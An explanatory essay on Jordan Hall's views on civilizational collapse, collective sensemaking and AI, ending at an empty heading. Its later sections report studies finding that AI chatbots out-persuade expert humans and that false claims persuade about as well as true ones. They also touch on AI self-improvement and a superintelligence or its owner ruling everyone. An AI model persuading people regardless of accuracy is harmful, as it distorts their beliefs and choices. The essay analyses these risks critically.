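# Jordan Hall on AI, Collective Reasoning and Civilizational Risk

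## Who is Jordan Hall, and what are Game A and Game B?

Jordan Hall, formerly Jordan Greenhall, is a technology entrepreneur and essayist who argues that modern civilization is losing its ability to reason and coordinate, and that it will destroy itself if it doesn't change. He founded Game B, a loose movement looking for a replacement for modern civilization, with former technology executive Jim Rutt and several others. His views on artificial intelligence grow out of that earlier work, and he thinks AI speeds up problems that are already under way.

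Hall spent a few years at Harvard Law School around the time the internet took off. According to The Jim Rutt Show's *EP8 Jordan “Greenhall” Hall and Game B*, he studied how technology and civilization shape each other, alongside Larry Lessig, Jonathan Zittrain and Cornel West. The Green Pill Podcast (2022) describes him as a co-founder of DivX, a digital video company, and one of the first employees of MP3.com, the online music company founded by Michael Robertson and Greg Flores. He later co-founded the Neurohacker Collective, which sells nootropics (supplements meant to sharpen thinking), and became its executive chairman. He was also a trustee of the Santa Fe Institute, where he met Rutt. The institute is a research centre for complexity science, the study of how intricate behaviour arises from many simple interacting parts.

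### From political party to "spore mode"

Rutt told the story in *Game B with Jim Rutt and Jordan Hall*, an episode of the Denizen podcast. Around 2008, he and Hall talked for three or four hours after a trustee meeting and found that they saw society's problems in much the same way. In 2012 Rutt wrote up his ideas in a 64-page document, now known as the "Rutt Doc", and sent it to Hall before anyone else. That September, eight or nine people flew to Staunton, Virginia, to decide what to do about it. They chose to start a political party, though Rutt freely admitted that they knew nothing about political parties.

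The Emancipation Party went public in late 2012 with 25 or 30 core members. Its platform included a "citizenship wage" similar to a universal basic income, a new monetary system, radical transparency and an end to the drug war. Hall first drew Game B on a whiteboard, at first only as a way to bring people to the party. The group kept meeting about every six weeks, and Game B gradually became its main project. Rutt came to think it was naive to expect ten reforms, added to the existing state and economy, to fix the world.

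The group then fell apart because one faction wanted to make better people, the other wanted to build better institutions, and they could not work together. Rutt found it ironic that people designing a civilization could not manage a community of at most a hundred, which he attributed to their never having discussed how to govern themselves. He told the members to go into "spore mode", carrying what they had learned into the world until conditions were right. The dates are slightly uncertain, since Rebel Wisdom, which interviewed original members in 2019, puts the founding in 2013 and the end of the in-person project a year later.

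The term came back into use around 2018, on Twitter and in a Facebook group that Rutt had set up in 2014 for the old members to meet. Hall said on Denizen that he had essentially no connection with this wider movement, and that marketers had turned the idea into something like pop music. Both founders now say that people and institutions have to change together.

### Why Game A is supposed to end

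Hall made his fullest case against Game A on the podcast The Jim Rutt Show (2019). In the show's *Transcript of Episode 8*, he starts with hunter-gatherer bands, which rarely grew past about 150 people. The anthropologist Robin Dunbar linked that limit to the number of relationships one human mind can track. In a group that small, everyone knows who shirks and who steals. Around the beginnings of agriculture, people got past this limit by inventing formal roles such as priest and king, which let strangers cooperate. These societies could outnumber any band, and they absorbed or killed their neighbours. Hall calls this pattern Game A and says it covers all of recorded history.

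Such societies keep collapsing, and Hall thinks the reason lies in the difference between complicated and complex systems, a distinction he takes from the management theorist Dave Snowden. A Boeing 777 is complicated because engineers can list every part, take the aircraft apart and put it back together. They can't do that with a hummingbird, which is complex, and small changes inside it may have effects that nobody can predict. Laws and bureaucracies are complicated but people are complex, and they eventually find the gaps in any set of rules. The society then adds more rules to close the gaps, but the new rules have gaps too.

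Meanwhile, its upkeep grows. Hall follows Joseph Tainter's *The Collapse of Complex Societies*, which argues that each further investment in problem-solving yields less than the one before. For example, Pennsylvanians once got oil with a shovel and a bucket, but later drillers needed rigs like the Deepwater Horizon. Rivals outside the borders can also copy the best inventions without carrying the same overhead, as the Germanic peoples did with Rome.

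None of this has to be fatal to the species. When Rome fell, China was more or less fine. Hall argues that technology has changed this, a point he made more compactly a few months later in The Jim Rutt Show's *EP26 Jordan Hall on the Game B Emergence* (2019). Rivalry rewards whoever gains power first, so competitors press ahead even when they can see the danger; he cites AI researchers who know they are in a race. Each round of technology increases the damage a rival can do and gives more people the ability to do it. Nuclear weapons took a superpower, whereas Hall expects gene editing to put comparable harm within reach of large criminal groups. Technology also makes society more fragile; a power cut would hardly have mattered 150 years ago. Unless the rivalry stops, Hall argues, these trends will eventually end the game.

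The argument rests on the multipolar trap, a situation in which each competitor must do something harmful because the others will. Hall calls the force behind it Moloch. In this example, which uses illustrative numbers that are not Hall's, two neighbouring states each choose whether to arm or hold back. Each cell gives the payoff to State 1, then to State 2.

| | State 2 holds back | State 2 arms |
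|---|---|---|
| **State 1 holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **State 1 arms** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If State 2 doesn't arm, State 1 gets 5 by arming and 3 by not arming. If State 2 arms, State 1 gets 1 by arming and 0 by not arming. Arming is better either way. The same is true for State 2, so both arm and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each. Suppose the weapons become more destructive, so that an unarmed state facing an armed one gets −10 and two armed states get −5 each. Arming is still better in every case, so the same reasoning now leads both states to a disastrous −5.

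This is a simplified version of Hall's argument, and it has a weak point. Suppose the weapons become so destructive that two armed states get −20 each. A state that is sure its rival will arm now does better to give way and take −10. Arming is no longer always the best choice, and the game has become what game theorists call "chicken", which is frightening but not hopeless. The nuclear powers have lived in something like it for decades, and Hall grants that humanity has avoided catastrophe so far. So rivalry and destructive technology do not by themselves guarantee collapse. Hall's argument also depends on the claim that such restraint will fail as dangerous technologies multiply and more people hold them. That may well be true, but the game theory does not show it.

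Hall explained on Denizen that cheating wins when two players meet only once, but cooperation can win when they keep meeting, as people in a band of 150 nearly always do. In the first table's game, if a partner would respond to a single betrayal by never holding back again, holding back is the better choice whenever the chance of another round is above one half. By Hall's account, trust breaks down in large societies because strangers are less likely to meet again, so cheating takes over. Rival states, however, meet constantly, which is one reason arms treaties exist.

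A theory that every civilization eventually falls is hard to test, but in 2019 Hall gave a timeframe for China. He called its social credit system a perfect case of using complication to manage complexity and, according to The Jim Rutt Show, said the country had about seven years left. That period ended in August 2026, and the Chinese state had not collapsed.

### What Game B would do differently

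On Denizen, Rutt defined the aim of Game B as "a new civilization-level social operating system". Hall prefers to offer several descriptions and let listeners notice what they share. On The Jim Rutt Show, he described Game B as the capacity to handle complexity without resorting to complicated systems. A complicated society responds to theft by writing a longer criminal code and hiring more police, while a band of people relies on everybody knowing everybody. Hall wants the band's kind of order for eight billion people, and he concedes that many people find this demoralizing because it sounds impossible.

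The founders' answer starts with small groups. Rutt says such a group needs "coherence", by which he means shared knowledge, vocabulary and values, held together by trust and good faith. He says he can often reach it with one other person, less easily with two or three, and never in a 25-person Zoom meeting, which is discouraging for anybody hoping to scale up. He proposes keeping communities at roughly Dunbar's number, or up to ten times that, and agreeing on protocols for how they trade, exchange messages and let people move between them. The model is the internet, where a simple shared protocol let very different networks connect.

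Hall argues that Game B would beat Game A, even though Game A has all the money and armies, because modern power depends on invention, and bonuses and bosses get in the way of inventive collaboration. In his numerical example, Game A starts with a million units of power and adds 100,000 each period, while Game B starts with 10,000 and grows by 10% each period. On these figures, Game B stays much smaller for a long time but overtakes Game A in the 71st period.

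The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends on assuming that Game A's growth doesn't compound. Adding 100,000 to a million is also growth of 10 percent, and if Game A kept growing at that rate, Game B would always be a hundredth of its size. Hall can't easily rule out compound growth for Game A, since his reason for expecting it to destroy itself is that its technology grows exponentially.

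On The Jim Rutt Show, Rutt raised a more practical worry, asking how 150 hippies could take charge of the world's energy before everything collapses. Hall raised the number to between 1,500 and 3,000 and replaced the hippies with "Vulcan Spartans". He imagined a complete small town, perhaps in Highland County, Virginia, with its own births, schools, food, energy and deaths. It would sell valuable products to the outside world while becoming less dependent on it. Newcomers would live there for a couple of years, absorb the culture and leave to found another town. Hall, who became a Christian some years later, compared the process to the spread of early Christianity.

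He also insists that Game B is hard to describe, because anyone who uses concepts formed in Game A may reintroduce Game A without noticing. He said on Denizen that a written definition misleads people who want to stop thinking, but can guide others as stars guide a sailor, without being the destination.

### The work with Schmachtenberger

After the Staunton group broke up, Hall worked in San Diego with Daniel Schmachtenberger, a writer on civilization design, and the philosopher Forrest Landry. He told Denizen that the three had separately reached the same conclusions from very different backgrounds, and that they spent much of their effort building a common language. Hall now uses some of that language himself, and he credits Schmachtenberger with describing Game A as "rivalrous" and bound to terminate itself. Hall and Schmachtenberger were also business colleagues, and Rebel Wisdom's *The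 War on Sensemaking* lists Schmachtenberger as director of research and development at the Neurohacker Collective.

Hall and Schmachtenberger seem to differ more in emphasis than in doctrine. Schmachtenberger has leaned towards public institutions. He is a founding member of the Consilience Project, which The Great Simplification's *Bend not Break #3* describes as an effort to improve public sensemaking and dialogue, and he discusses governance and new forms of public education in *Ep80 Daniel Schmachtenberger on Better Sensemaking*. When Hall was asked on Denizen where to begin, he said with being a better parent and not behaving badly on Twitter. The distinction is not sharp, however, because the host had understood Schmachtenberger to favour upgrading individuals first. She had assumed the same of Hall, who answered that he would rather heal people back to an ordinary human baseline than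 engineer superhumans.

### Critics and replies

The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff makes the most pointed attack in *What's a Meta For?* (2022). He describes a circle of mostly white men who appear on each other's podcasts and promise a future that ordinary people supposedly cannot grasp. He quotes Hall as saying of Game B, "I cannot define it in any finite set of statements." He also accuses its supporters of wanting to reboot civilization all at once, with no real theory of change and little care for the people the transition would hurt.

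Others have also complained of vagueness. In *Daniel Schmachtenberger, Jamie Wheal & Jordan Hall*, Christopher Kavanagh and Matthew Browne, who host the podcast Decoding the Gurus, compared defining "sensemaking" to stapling a jellyfish to a wall. They were criticizing Hall's wider vocabulary rather than Game B itself, and they returned to the complaint in Decoding the Gurus' *A Sense-Making Odyssey, Part 2* (2025). Friends of the movement have also found Game B hard to define. Rutt died in May 2026, and in *howdy on the other side*, a reader's tribute beneath Jonathan Rowson's obituary recalls guests at a roast of Rutt wondering what Game B was. He was still working on a book about Game B, according to Life Itself's *In Memoriam Jim Rutt*.

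Rutt argued on Denizen that a project should be loosely defined while people are still working out what it means. That is reasonable for a research programme, but less reassuring for a movement whose supporters hope families will move house for it. Hall himself said that the stakes are highest for people who uproot their children.

The charge of elitism is harder to settle. Hall says that everyone already plays Game B, most people at level zero, and that anyone can choose to play it better. Yet he has guessed that people today operate at about a tenth of normal human capacity, and his town would admit newcomers only under strict conditions. As for Rushkoff's remark about who does the talking, the three people Rutt credits with refining the theory (Hall, Schmachtenberger and Landry) are all men.

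Rushkoff's claim that there is no theory of change is weaker. Rutt's plan was gradual: start many small "Proto-B" settlements, give them different rules on matters such as economic equality, link them together and keep what works. He invited Rushkoff to debate this on The Jim Rutt Show's *Currents 079* (2023). But the plan lacked results. On Denizen, neither founder named a settlement that already lived this way, and Rutt said outright that theory alone would not be enough. Hall answered that good theory lets expensive experiments fail "interestingly". He added that many intentional communities collapse because they work on looking like the brochure and neglect the foundations.

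## Why does Hall think societies are losing the ability to reason together?

Game B depends on people agreeing about what is happening around them, and Hall thinks modern societies are getting worse at this. He calls it sensemaking, which means working out what is going on well enough to act on it, alone or together. The organizational theorist Karl Weick introduced the word to his field in the 1970s and later used it to analyse the Mann Gulch wildfire, which killed 13 firefighters. Drossbucket's *speedrun sensemaking* (2021) records a blogger's hour of research into the word's meaning and origins, which ended before the blogger found a link between Weick and the internet scene around Hall. By May 2020, Hall saw a crisis of sensemaking at the centre of the pandemic, the economic turmoil and climate change, according to Radio Evolve's *Are We in a Crisis of Sense Making?* (2020).

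### The Blue Church

Hall traces the crisis to the decline of what he calls the Blue Church, the twentieth-century system in which broadcast media, universities and experts settled what the public took to be true. He explained the idea in a Medium essay, "Understanding the Blue Church", and in a video for Big Think.

The system let hundreds of millions of people make the decisions they had to make together, even though nobody could investigate every question alone. During the Second World War, military planners learned to use statistics to decide how to move ships across the Atlantic and run bombing raids. After the war they took the same methods into business, and Hall treats this style of management as the basis of the post-war order.

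Television gave the managers an audience that could not answer back. When America had three networks, three anchors spoke to the whole country, and each viewer was one of perhaps 30 million. Hall sees the same one-way communication in a lecture hall with 500 students. Children who mostly receive information this way grow up to expect it.

Hall names the result after the Encyclopaedia Britannica and the news anchor Walter Cronkite. For example (the example is not Hall's), to settle whether eating fat causes heart disease, institutions choose experts, who debate the question in universities and think tanks and then issue one authoritative answer. Broadcasters spread the answer, and the public accepts it and changes what it eats for breakfast, though most people never see the debate.

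Social pressure also kept people in agreement. In a passage that the economist Arnold Kling quotes in *Jordan Greenhall on media and society*, Hall writes that holding "good opinion" shows you are part of the tribe, and that failing to express it can be ruinous. Hall doesn't think anybody designed the system, and he doesn't use "control" as an insult, because he thinks a large society needs some way to make decisions. But he ties the Blue Church closely to the Democratic Party establishment.

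The internet broke the arrangement by letting the audience answer. Some people still have far more followers than others, but speech is no longer reserved for a few. Hall's example is Pepsi's protest-themed advertisement of 2017, which he considers typical broadcast thinking. The company sent out a message, and viewers picked it apart. He says that people now recognize how it feels when someone tries to influence their emotions, and that such attempts no longer work on them.

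### The forecasts of 2017

Soon after Donald Trump took office, Hall used this theory to explain the election in *Situational Assessment 2017* (2017). The only parallel he could find was the American Revolution. He described two sides, the "Trump Insurgency", a term he took from the writer John Robb, and the Establishment, which included the Blue Church. The name "Blue Church" came from a Reddit user, who also supplied "Red Religion" for the new culture rising against it.

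Hall expected them to fight on four fronts:

- **Communications:** Trump was going around newspapers and television with direct tweets, and Hall thought he meant to destroy them.
- **The "deep state":** Hall expected the contest with career officials, who make up most of the machinery of government, to be the most dangerous.
- **Globalism:** Trump had just abandoned the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement that had looked unstoppable, with an ease that astounded Hall.
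- **Culture:** The Red Religion had grown up under constant Blue criticism and become immune to it, as bacteria do to an antibiotic.

Hall saw the underlying conflict as a contest between two kinds of collective intelligence. He argued that groups invent the plans that individuals carry out, so the side that best combines its members' insights can beat a stronger opponent. Trump's side was decentralized and reacted faster, but Hall did not expect its advantage to last because he considered tribalism unstable. He guessed that the eventual winner would be "more purple than red or blue". He also warned readers that on the deepest questions he would "definitely miss wildly".

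Some of Hall's forecasts are specific enough to check. He expected the influence of the New York Times, CNN, the Washington Post and MSNBC to be near zero within two to four years, and said it wouldn't surprise him if several of them closed. Four years later all four were still in business, and the Times had more than doubled its subscriptions. When the networks called the 2020 election for Joe Biden, crowds were celebrating in the streets within minutes, though millions of Trump's voters refused to believe the result. Established media had lost influence over part of the country, which was a real change, but their overall influence was still far from zero.

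He also predicted that trying to impeach Trump in the next 12 to 24 months would almost certainly be a disaster for the deep state and leave Trump stronger. The House of Representatives did not impeach Trump until December 2019, outside that window, so the prediction was never strictly tested. The closest case went against it, since Trump lost the election nine months after the Senate acquitted him.

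Hall's forecast about social media was more accurate, though he set no date. He said that the insurgency would have to capture platforms such as Twitter or move to friendlier ones such as Gab. Gab stayed small, but Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022 and restored Trump's account, and by then Trump had his own platform. Hall's most ambitious forecast was that the Establishment had four or five years to hold off the insurgency or lose that phase of the war. This forecast is the hardest to judge because Trump left office after four years but returned four years later, so both sides can claim to be right.

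### Simulated thinking and COVID-19

Hall also has an explanation for why capable institutions fail to adapt. He opened his 2019 interview on The Jim Rutt Show by distinguishing thinking from "simulated thinking". The fuller account in exploriter's *simulated thinking* is second-hand, and some of its detail may not be Hall's. It describes thinking as switching between an adaptive mode, which explores and learns, and an optimized mode, which runs on habit. For example, a commuter drives the usual route almost without noticing, but has to look around when the bridge is closed. Simulated thinking is getting stuck in the optimized mode and mistaking it for all of thinking. Since institutions reward speed and polish, a person can look clever for years while losing touch with a world that has changed.

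This describes something real that is familiar from planning meetings. But exploriter adds that people caught in simulated thinking see genuine thinking as error or hostility. If so, anyone whom everybody rejects, including a crank, can take the rejection as a good sign.

Hall applied the wider framework to the pandemic on March 25, 2020, in The Jim Rutt Show's *Extra* (2020). Rutt pointed out that intelligence reports had raised the possibility of a pandemic by late December, and that spending $10 million on early testing work would have been sensible then, but nobody did it. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Extra*, Hall blamed the Blue Church. Information had to pass from the agencies through the epidemiologists to a few decision-makers, who became a bottleneck and couldn't keep up with an exponentially spreading virus. He compared this to planting a single crop.

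He imagined a highly distributed version of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), in which as few as nine people could start spending on medical supplies, and others would join them as the signs grew stronger. Rutt suggested a budget of a billion dollars a year, allocated by 10,000 people. Hall replied that the design had many flaws but was a good direction.

The American testing failure fits his account well. The CDC sent out faulty kits in February 2020, and federal rules kept most other laboratories from using their own tests until the end of the month. South Korea's success is hard to reconcile with it, because a central agency there had private companies producing tests within weeks. Hall also listened respectfully to a modeller named Levitt, who expected the epidemic to die down, though Hall did not endorse the forecast. COVID-19 went on to kill more than a million Americans.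 Hall conceded that even a distributed network needs some way to settle disputes over such forecasts. He suggested letting regions make different choices, as Italy and Spain had, but admitted that a virus crosses borders.

### Rebel Wisdom

These ideas spread chiefly through Rebel Wisdom, a video channel co-founded by the British journalist David Fuller. The channel used Hall's frameworks in a series on truth in the digital age and filmed him in conversation with the psychologist John Vervaeke. Its best-known films are probably the five parts of "The War on Sensemaking", including *The War on Sensemaking IV* (2020). Schmachtenberger appeared in four of the five. Another podcast, Other Life, advertised a paid course called Sensemaking 101 as eight weeks of training in judgment, thinking, speaking and relating.

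The scene offered practical advice as well as theory. Under "Rule Omega", a listener who dislikes 95% of a political rant tries to hear the 5% that is true. The podcaster Eamon Armstrong, in *Finding Sovereignty in a Mad World*, says Hall's essays were pivotal in forming his worldview, and Rutt praised the channel in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 007* as a leading example of distributed sensemaking. Outsiders were more mixed in their views. drossbucket liked the idea of an "information immune system" and found the scene warmer than the old sceptics' movement, but wondered what its intellectual foundations were. A commenter on Kling's blog complained that Hall loves to hand down his understanding to a passive audience, which is the model he criticizes.

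Rebel Wisdom has since closed. Fuller looked back on it in Other Life's *how the intellectual dark web ended with david fuller* and discussed COVID-19 and audience capture, in which a speaker gradually becomes whatever followers reward. Audience capture complicates Hall's theory because an audience that can answer back can also lead the speaker away from the truth.

### Was opinion ever so centralized?

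Much early research on the media suggests that it wasn't. The sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld and his colleagues followed voters in Erie County, Ohio, through the 1940 presidential campaign and found that the campaign converted few of them. People relied heavily on friends and family, and they were good at ignoring what they didn't want to hear. Later studies of media campaigns mostly had similar results.

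Hall could make the same good reply that Todd Gitlin made in *Media Sociology*, that this research tradition had lost sight of the media's power to define which political activity counts as normal and legitimate. A network can determine what an election is about without changing any votes. This argument is close to Hall's Blue Church theory and makes it more plausible, but also harder to test.

The timing is more of a problem. The share of Americans who trusted the federal government fell from about three quarters in 1964 to about a third in 1974, after Vietnam and Watergate, when the three networks were near their peak. If broadcasting held society together and the internet pulled it apart, the shared picture should have survived until the 1990s. Trust also varies widely between countries. Nearly everyone in Finland is online, yet roughly two thirds of Finns trust most news, about twice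 the share of Americans. The internet may well have weakened the old authorities, but something else must explain why it weakened them so much more in some places.

Hall could answer that trust is only one part of coherence, or that Finland will follow later. He could fit almost any result to the theory this way unless he says in advance what he expects and by when. He made a prediction of that kind about the newspapers in 2017, and it was wrong.

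### What AI adds

Hall expects AI to make matters worse by sharply increasing deception and manipulation. Unlike a broadcaster, which had to send everyone the same message, a chatbot can argue with each person separately and answer every objection. Researchers have now measured how well this works.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of AI with skilled humans. It covers four experiments, with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. In the political experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The control group chatted about something non-political. The human persuaders included debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition and were competing for prizes of up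 to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI seems to persuade better than people because it makes more claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and only tied with the coached debaters. AI also got people to give more money. When participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity, AI raised donations by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for professional canvassers.

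When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the effect of human persuaders. An earlier experiment, in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), found that 36% to 42% of AI's effect remained after a month.

Even a temporary effect counts against Hall's claim that people now see through attempts to influence them. In *Just the Facts* (2026), researchers had an AI argue with people about conspiracy theories they believed. Telling participants that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken the effect, and belief still fell by about nine points. Other kinds of preparation may work better. According to *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), a brief lesson about AI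 gives some protection.

The conspiracy experiment also shows that AI can improve people's sensemaking. An AI that supplied relevant facts and counterarguments, with no instruction to persuade, reduced belief by almost 12 points, while one that had to persuade without evidence was much less effective. However, Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and that the share of false claims had almost no bearing on whether participants thought their partner had lied. They conclude that the accuracy of AI persuasion will depend more on whoever builds and deploys the system than on its audience. Hall would rather give people their own AI to filter out deception.

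## Why does Hall say AI cannot be aligned with humanity, and what does he propose?

Hall argues on religious grounds that people can align AI only with something that has a soul. He thinks individuals have souls but humanity as a whole does not. He made the case in February 2025 in The Jim Rutt Show's *Jordan Hall on AI, the Commons, and the Church*, a conversation prompted by one of his tweets. He proposes instead an AI that belongs to one person.

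### The religious turn

This vocabulary was fairly new to him. In November 2023 he discussed ChatGPT with Jonathan Pageau, an icon carver who makes videos about religious symbolism. The topics of Pageau's *Artificial Intelligence in Biblical Terms* (2023) include angels and demons, whether engineers are "building a god", and how a god differs from a genie. A clip that seems to come from this talk, *I Hope People Are Confused When They Say This*, explains the difference between a god and a genie. A genie gives people the power to carry out whatever they wish for, side effects included. A god in the old sense is more like a king, a pattern that rules people from above. War is an example, because once it takes hold, the people fighting can't simply agree to stop.

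Hall had recently converted to Christianity when Rutt interviewed him in February 2024 for The Jim Rutt Show's *EP 223 Jordan Hall on Cities, Civiums, and Becoming Christian* (2024). That September, in Pageau's *The End of Strategy* (2024), Hall and Pageau discussed whether the conversion had changed Hall's views on engineering society. By 2025 Hall was using Saint Paul's word "principality" for the highest principle a group serves, and he named two principalities, Mammon and Moloch. Mammon is the market when it pursues money cut off from any higher value; Hall calls a market that still serves such values free enterprise. Moloch, his older name for the force behind the multipolar trap, is what the state becomes when it is cut off from higher values. He saw the argument that America must invest $500 billion in AI or China will win as an example of Moloch.

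### Soul, community and society

Hall thinks AI should be governed by the commons, a third mode of organization that he considers more fundamental than the market or the state. Most people who argue about governing AI assume that one of those two must do it. Foragers would have had no word for the commons because they lived in it, but the English needed one once private property had taken over and only patches of shared land remained.

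Hall also calls this third mode the church. A church, in his sense, is any group, Christian or not, whose shared practices bind its members under a common highest value. Ancient Athens qualifies because the Athenians held that their city belonged to Athena, and worshipping her made them one people. The binding gives the group a soul, by which Hall means a real organizing principle that makes it one whole. He calls a group with a soul a community. A society is held together only by rules and procedures, and Hall regards it as what remains when a community loses its soul.

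What he wants from alignment is a relationship between AI and people like the one within a community. His argument then goes as follows:

1. People can align AI, in this sense, only with something that has a soul.
2. Humanity is an abstraction and has no soul.
3. So nobody can align AI with humanity.
4. Individuals do have souls, so people can align AI with individuals, and in principle with communities.

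He adds that alignment has failed so far because the people working on it rely on technique and procedure, which have not even aligned society with itself.

Aristotle took the soul to be the organizing principle of a living thing, which Rutt pictured as the self-correcting loops that keep a body going. Rutt objected that societies hold together too, so they presumably have such loops, even if nobody has identified them yet. Hall replied that this was wrong, because a society is a group without a soul, and a group that has one is a community.

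That reply is true by definition, because if "society" means a group without a soul, no society can have one. But Rutt was asking whether the large populations we actually live in have an organizing principle, and relabelling them doesn't answer that question.

Hall's other remarks make the problem worse. When Rutt asked about a secular commune that follows no god, Hall said that most such groups worship something without admitting it, such as money, reason or a guru, while others are falling apart and continue out of inertia. Rutt then offered the principle of human well-being within ecological limits, and Hall counted it as a religion. Modern society should also pass such a generous test, since Hall himself says that it serves Mammon and that the race to build AI worships the feedback loop between intelligence and power. Those are organizing principles, even if they are ugly. Hall could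 answer that an idol never makes people whole, but then "soul" means a *good* organizing principle, and he still needs to explain how to tell good ones from bad.

Hall's conclusion is also weaker than the Jim Rutt Show's summary of the episode suggests, which calls alignment with humanity "by definition impossible". Hall granted that it could work if all of humanity first came into communion, his word for the process that gives a group its soul. Rutt thought this might take a hundred years, with luck, and Hall agreed that it was unlikely to happen in time. So his claim is that humanity is not united enough and is unlikely to become so in time, which is much easier to defend than the claim that alignment is impossible by definition.

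### Does alignment need a soul?

AI researchers, unlike Hall, usually use "alignment" to mean making a system pursue what its makers or users intend, or what is good. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares, interviewed by Rutt in *Nate Soares on Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All*, treats it as the problem of pointing a mind at a target, and considers goodness a very narrow target. Alignment in this sense doesn't require the target to have a soul. Engineers can try to train a model to refuse to help anyone make nerve gas, and their success doesn't depend on whether humanity is a single whole. Hall's first premise is therefore plausible only for the special relationship he calls alignment.

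A related but better argument is that humanity may not have a settled will for an AI to follow. Suppose three people rank three policies on advanced AI (this example is not Hall's).

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person 1** | Ban | Regulate | Leave alone |
| **Person 2** | Regulate | Leave alone | Ban |
| **Person 3** | Leave alone | Ban | Regulate |

Two of the three people prefer a ban to regulation, two prefer regulation to leaving AI alone, and two prefer leaving it alone to a ban. Whichever policy an AI picks, a majority would prefer another, so it can't follow an instruction to do what the majority wants. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century. They can appear in a village as easily as in a species, so they aren't a reason to favour communities. People whose preferences form a cycle can also still agree on a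 great deal. All three would presumably like to stay alive, and an AI that reliably respected that wish would avoid the outcome Soares fears most.

Hall's claim that AI can be aligned with individuals is more convincing than his claim that it cannot be aligned with humanity. The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen reaches a similar view in *Guardian Angels* (2026) without any theory of the soul. Branwen argues that nobody knows how to solve alignment in general, but a system that imitates one person can ask that person whenever it is unsure. This mostly avoids the philosophical puzzles about what is good and what to do when people disagree.

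It is less clear how Hall's "relationship" would work. In *The Transcendent OODA Loop*, a mid-2026 interview on the No Way Out podcast, he said that large language models categorically lack a soul. If alignment resembles membership of a community, an AI without a soul has nothing to contribute. Hall's answer in 2025 was that the person's soul would govern the AI. That is coherent, but it returns him to what researchers ordinarily mean by alignment, a system that does what its user wants.

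### Why Hall ranks AI apart

Rutt asked what makes AI worse than nuclear weapons, engineered viruses or "forever chemicals", the long-lasting industrial compounds used in products such as Teflon. Hall said that he, Schmachtenberger and Landry had distinguished catastrophic dangers from existential ones. Most of Rutt's examples were catastrophic, meaning that they might wreck advanced civilization but some people would probably survive. Hall put AI in the existential group because a better AI helps people build the next one, whereas a factory that produces forever chemicals doesn't get better at producing them as they pile up.

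Hall thinks the loop of AI improving AI starts much earlier than in the usual version, where it begins when an AI slightly better than a human designs its own successor. Suppose AI triples a programmer's output, so that 3,000 hours of work take 1,000. If programmers spend some of the saved time on improving AI, the next version might multiply their output by ten, and the same job would take 300 hours. The AI can still be well below human level, because people and companies are using it to build the next version. Money strengthens the loop, since a programmer whose rival pays for a more powerful model has to pay for it too, and the subscriptions fund the next model.

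The work that isn't programming limits how fast this goes. *Guardian Angels* appeals to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the part of a process that can't be sped up limits how much faster the whole can run. Suppose a new model needs Hall's 3,000 hours of programming and another 3,000 of experiments and training runs that AI can't shorten. Tripling the speed of programming cuts the total from 6,000 hours to 4,000, making the whole job 1.5 times as fast. A tenfold gain cuts it to 3,300 hours, or about 1.8 times as fast. Even instant programming would only double the speed.

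That limit would change if AI sped up the experiments too. On No Way Out, Hall compared the loop to compound interest and said that its effects are already visible in the competition between AI companies, though nobody knows whether it has a cap.

Feedback alone doesn't make a danger existential, though. An engineered virus also has a feedback loop, since every infection produces more virus, but Hall puts it in the lesser category. We could know that a loop makes AI more powerful and still not know what the AI or its owners will do with the power. Hall needs a separate argument for that, which he bases on values.

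### Feudalism without duties

If only the state and the market steer AI, Hall expects power to concentrate among the people closest to the AI development loop, and he named Elon Musk and Sam Altman. He argues that a programmer whose tools multiply output a hundredfold will drive out one whose tools multiply it by three. To keep up, he says, those near the centre will have to give up every value that doesn't serve intelligence or power.

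Rutt called this neo-feudalism, with lords who own the resources, knights who can afford the best tools, yeomen with weaker ones and everybody else on welfare. Hall thought real feudalism was better because a medieval king received loyalty from those below him and owed it to God. A king who plundered his peasants might get away with it, but he was breaking a duty that everyone recognized. The new lords, by contrast, would keep a yeoman only while he was useful.

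Branwen reaches much the same conclusion through economics. Companies keep human workers while AI needs them, but once those workers become the bottleneck, companies profit by removing them. Both arguments hold even if nobody is malicious, but they assume that governments and voters won't step in. Hall's scenario also largely depends on a state whose only purpose is winning.

Rutt also asked about a single superintelligent AI, or its owner, ruling everyone. Hall found that plausible but didn't think it mattered much, because he expects every version to end in what he calls entropy, the gradual loss of a community's values and relationships. He contrasted a small-town café, where the owner knows everyone and young couples meet, with a Manhattan Starbucks, where an employee asks for your name, misspells it on the cup and forgets it. He said people would eventually either cease to exist or cease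 to be themselves, so his idea of existential risk is broader than extinction.

Hall's claim that any society without communion must run down completely, and quickly, is a guess. Physical entropy rises in a closed system because of a well-tested law, but he offers no comparable law for culture. Many people will recognize the café he describes, but Manhattan also has plenty of churches, clubs and cafés where the owner does know everyone.

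Hall has since told No Way Out that he had moved from relative pessimism about AI to meaningful optimism. His reason involves the OODA loop, the military strategist John Boyd's account of how a fighter observes, orients, decides and acts. Hall believes there is one best way of running this loop in any environment, that competition will push AI towards it, and that an AI of this kind "looks pretty good for us humans". His optimism depends on that last claim, but he didn't explain it. In 2025 he had argued that competition strips out every value except power. His optimism is hard to accept unless he can show what was wrong with that argument.

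### Intimate AI

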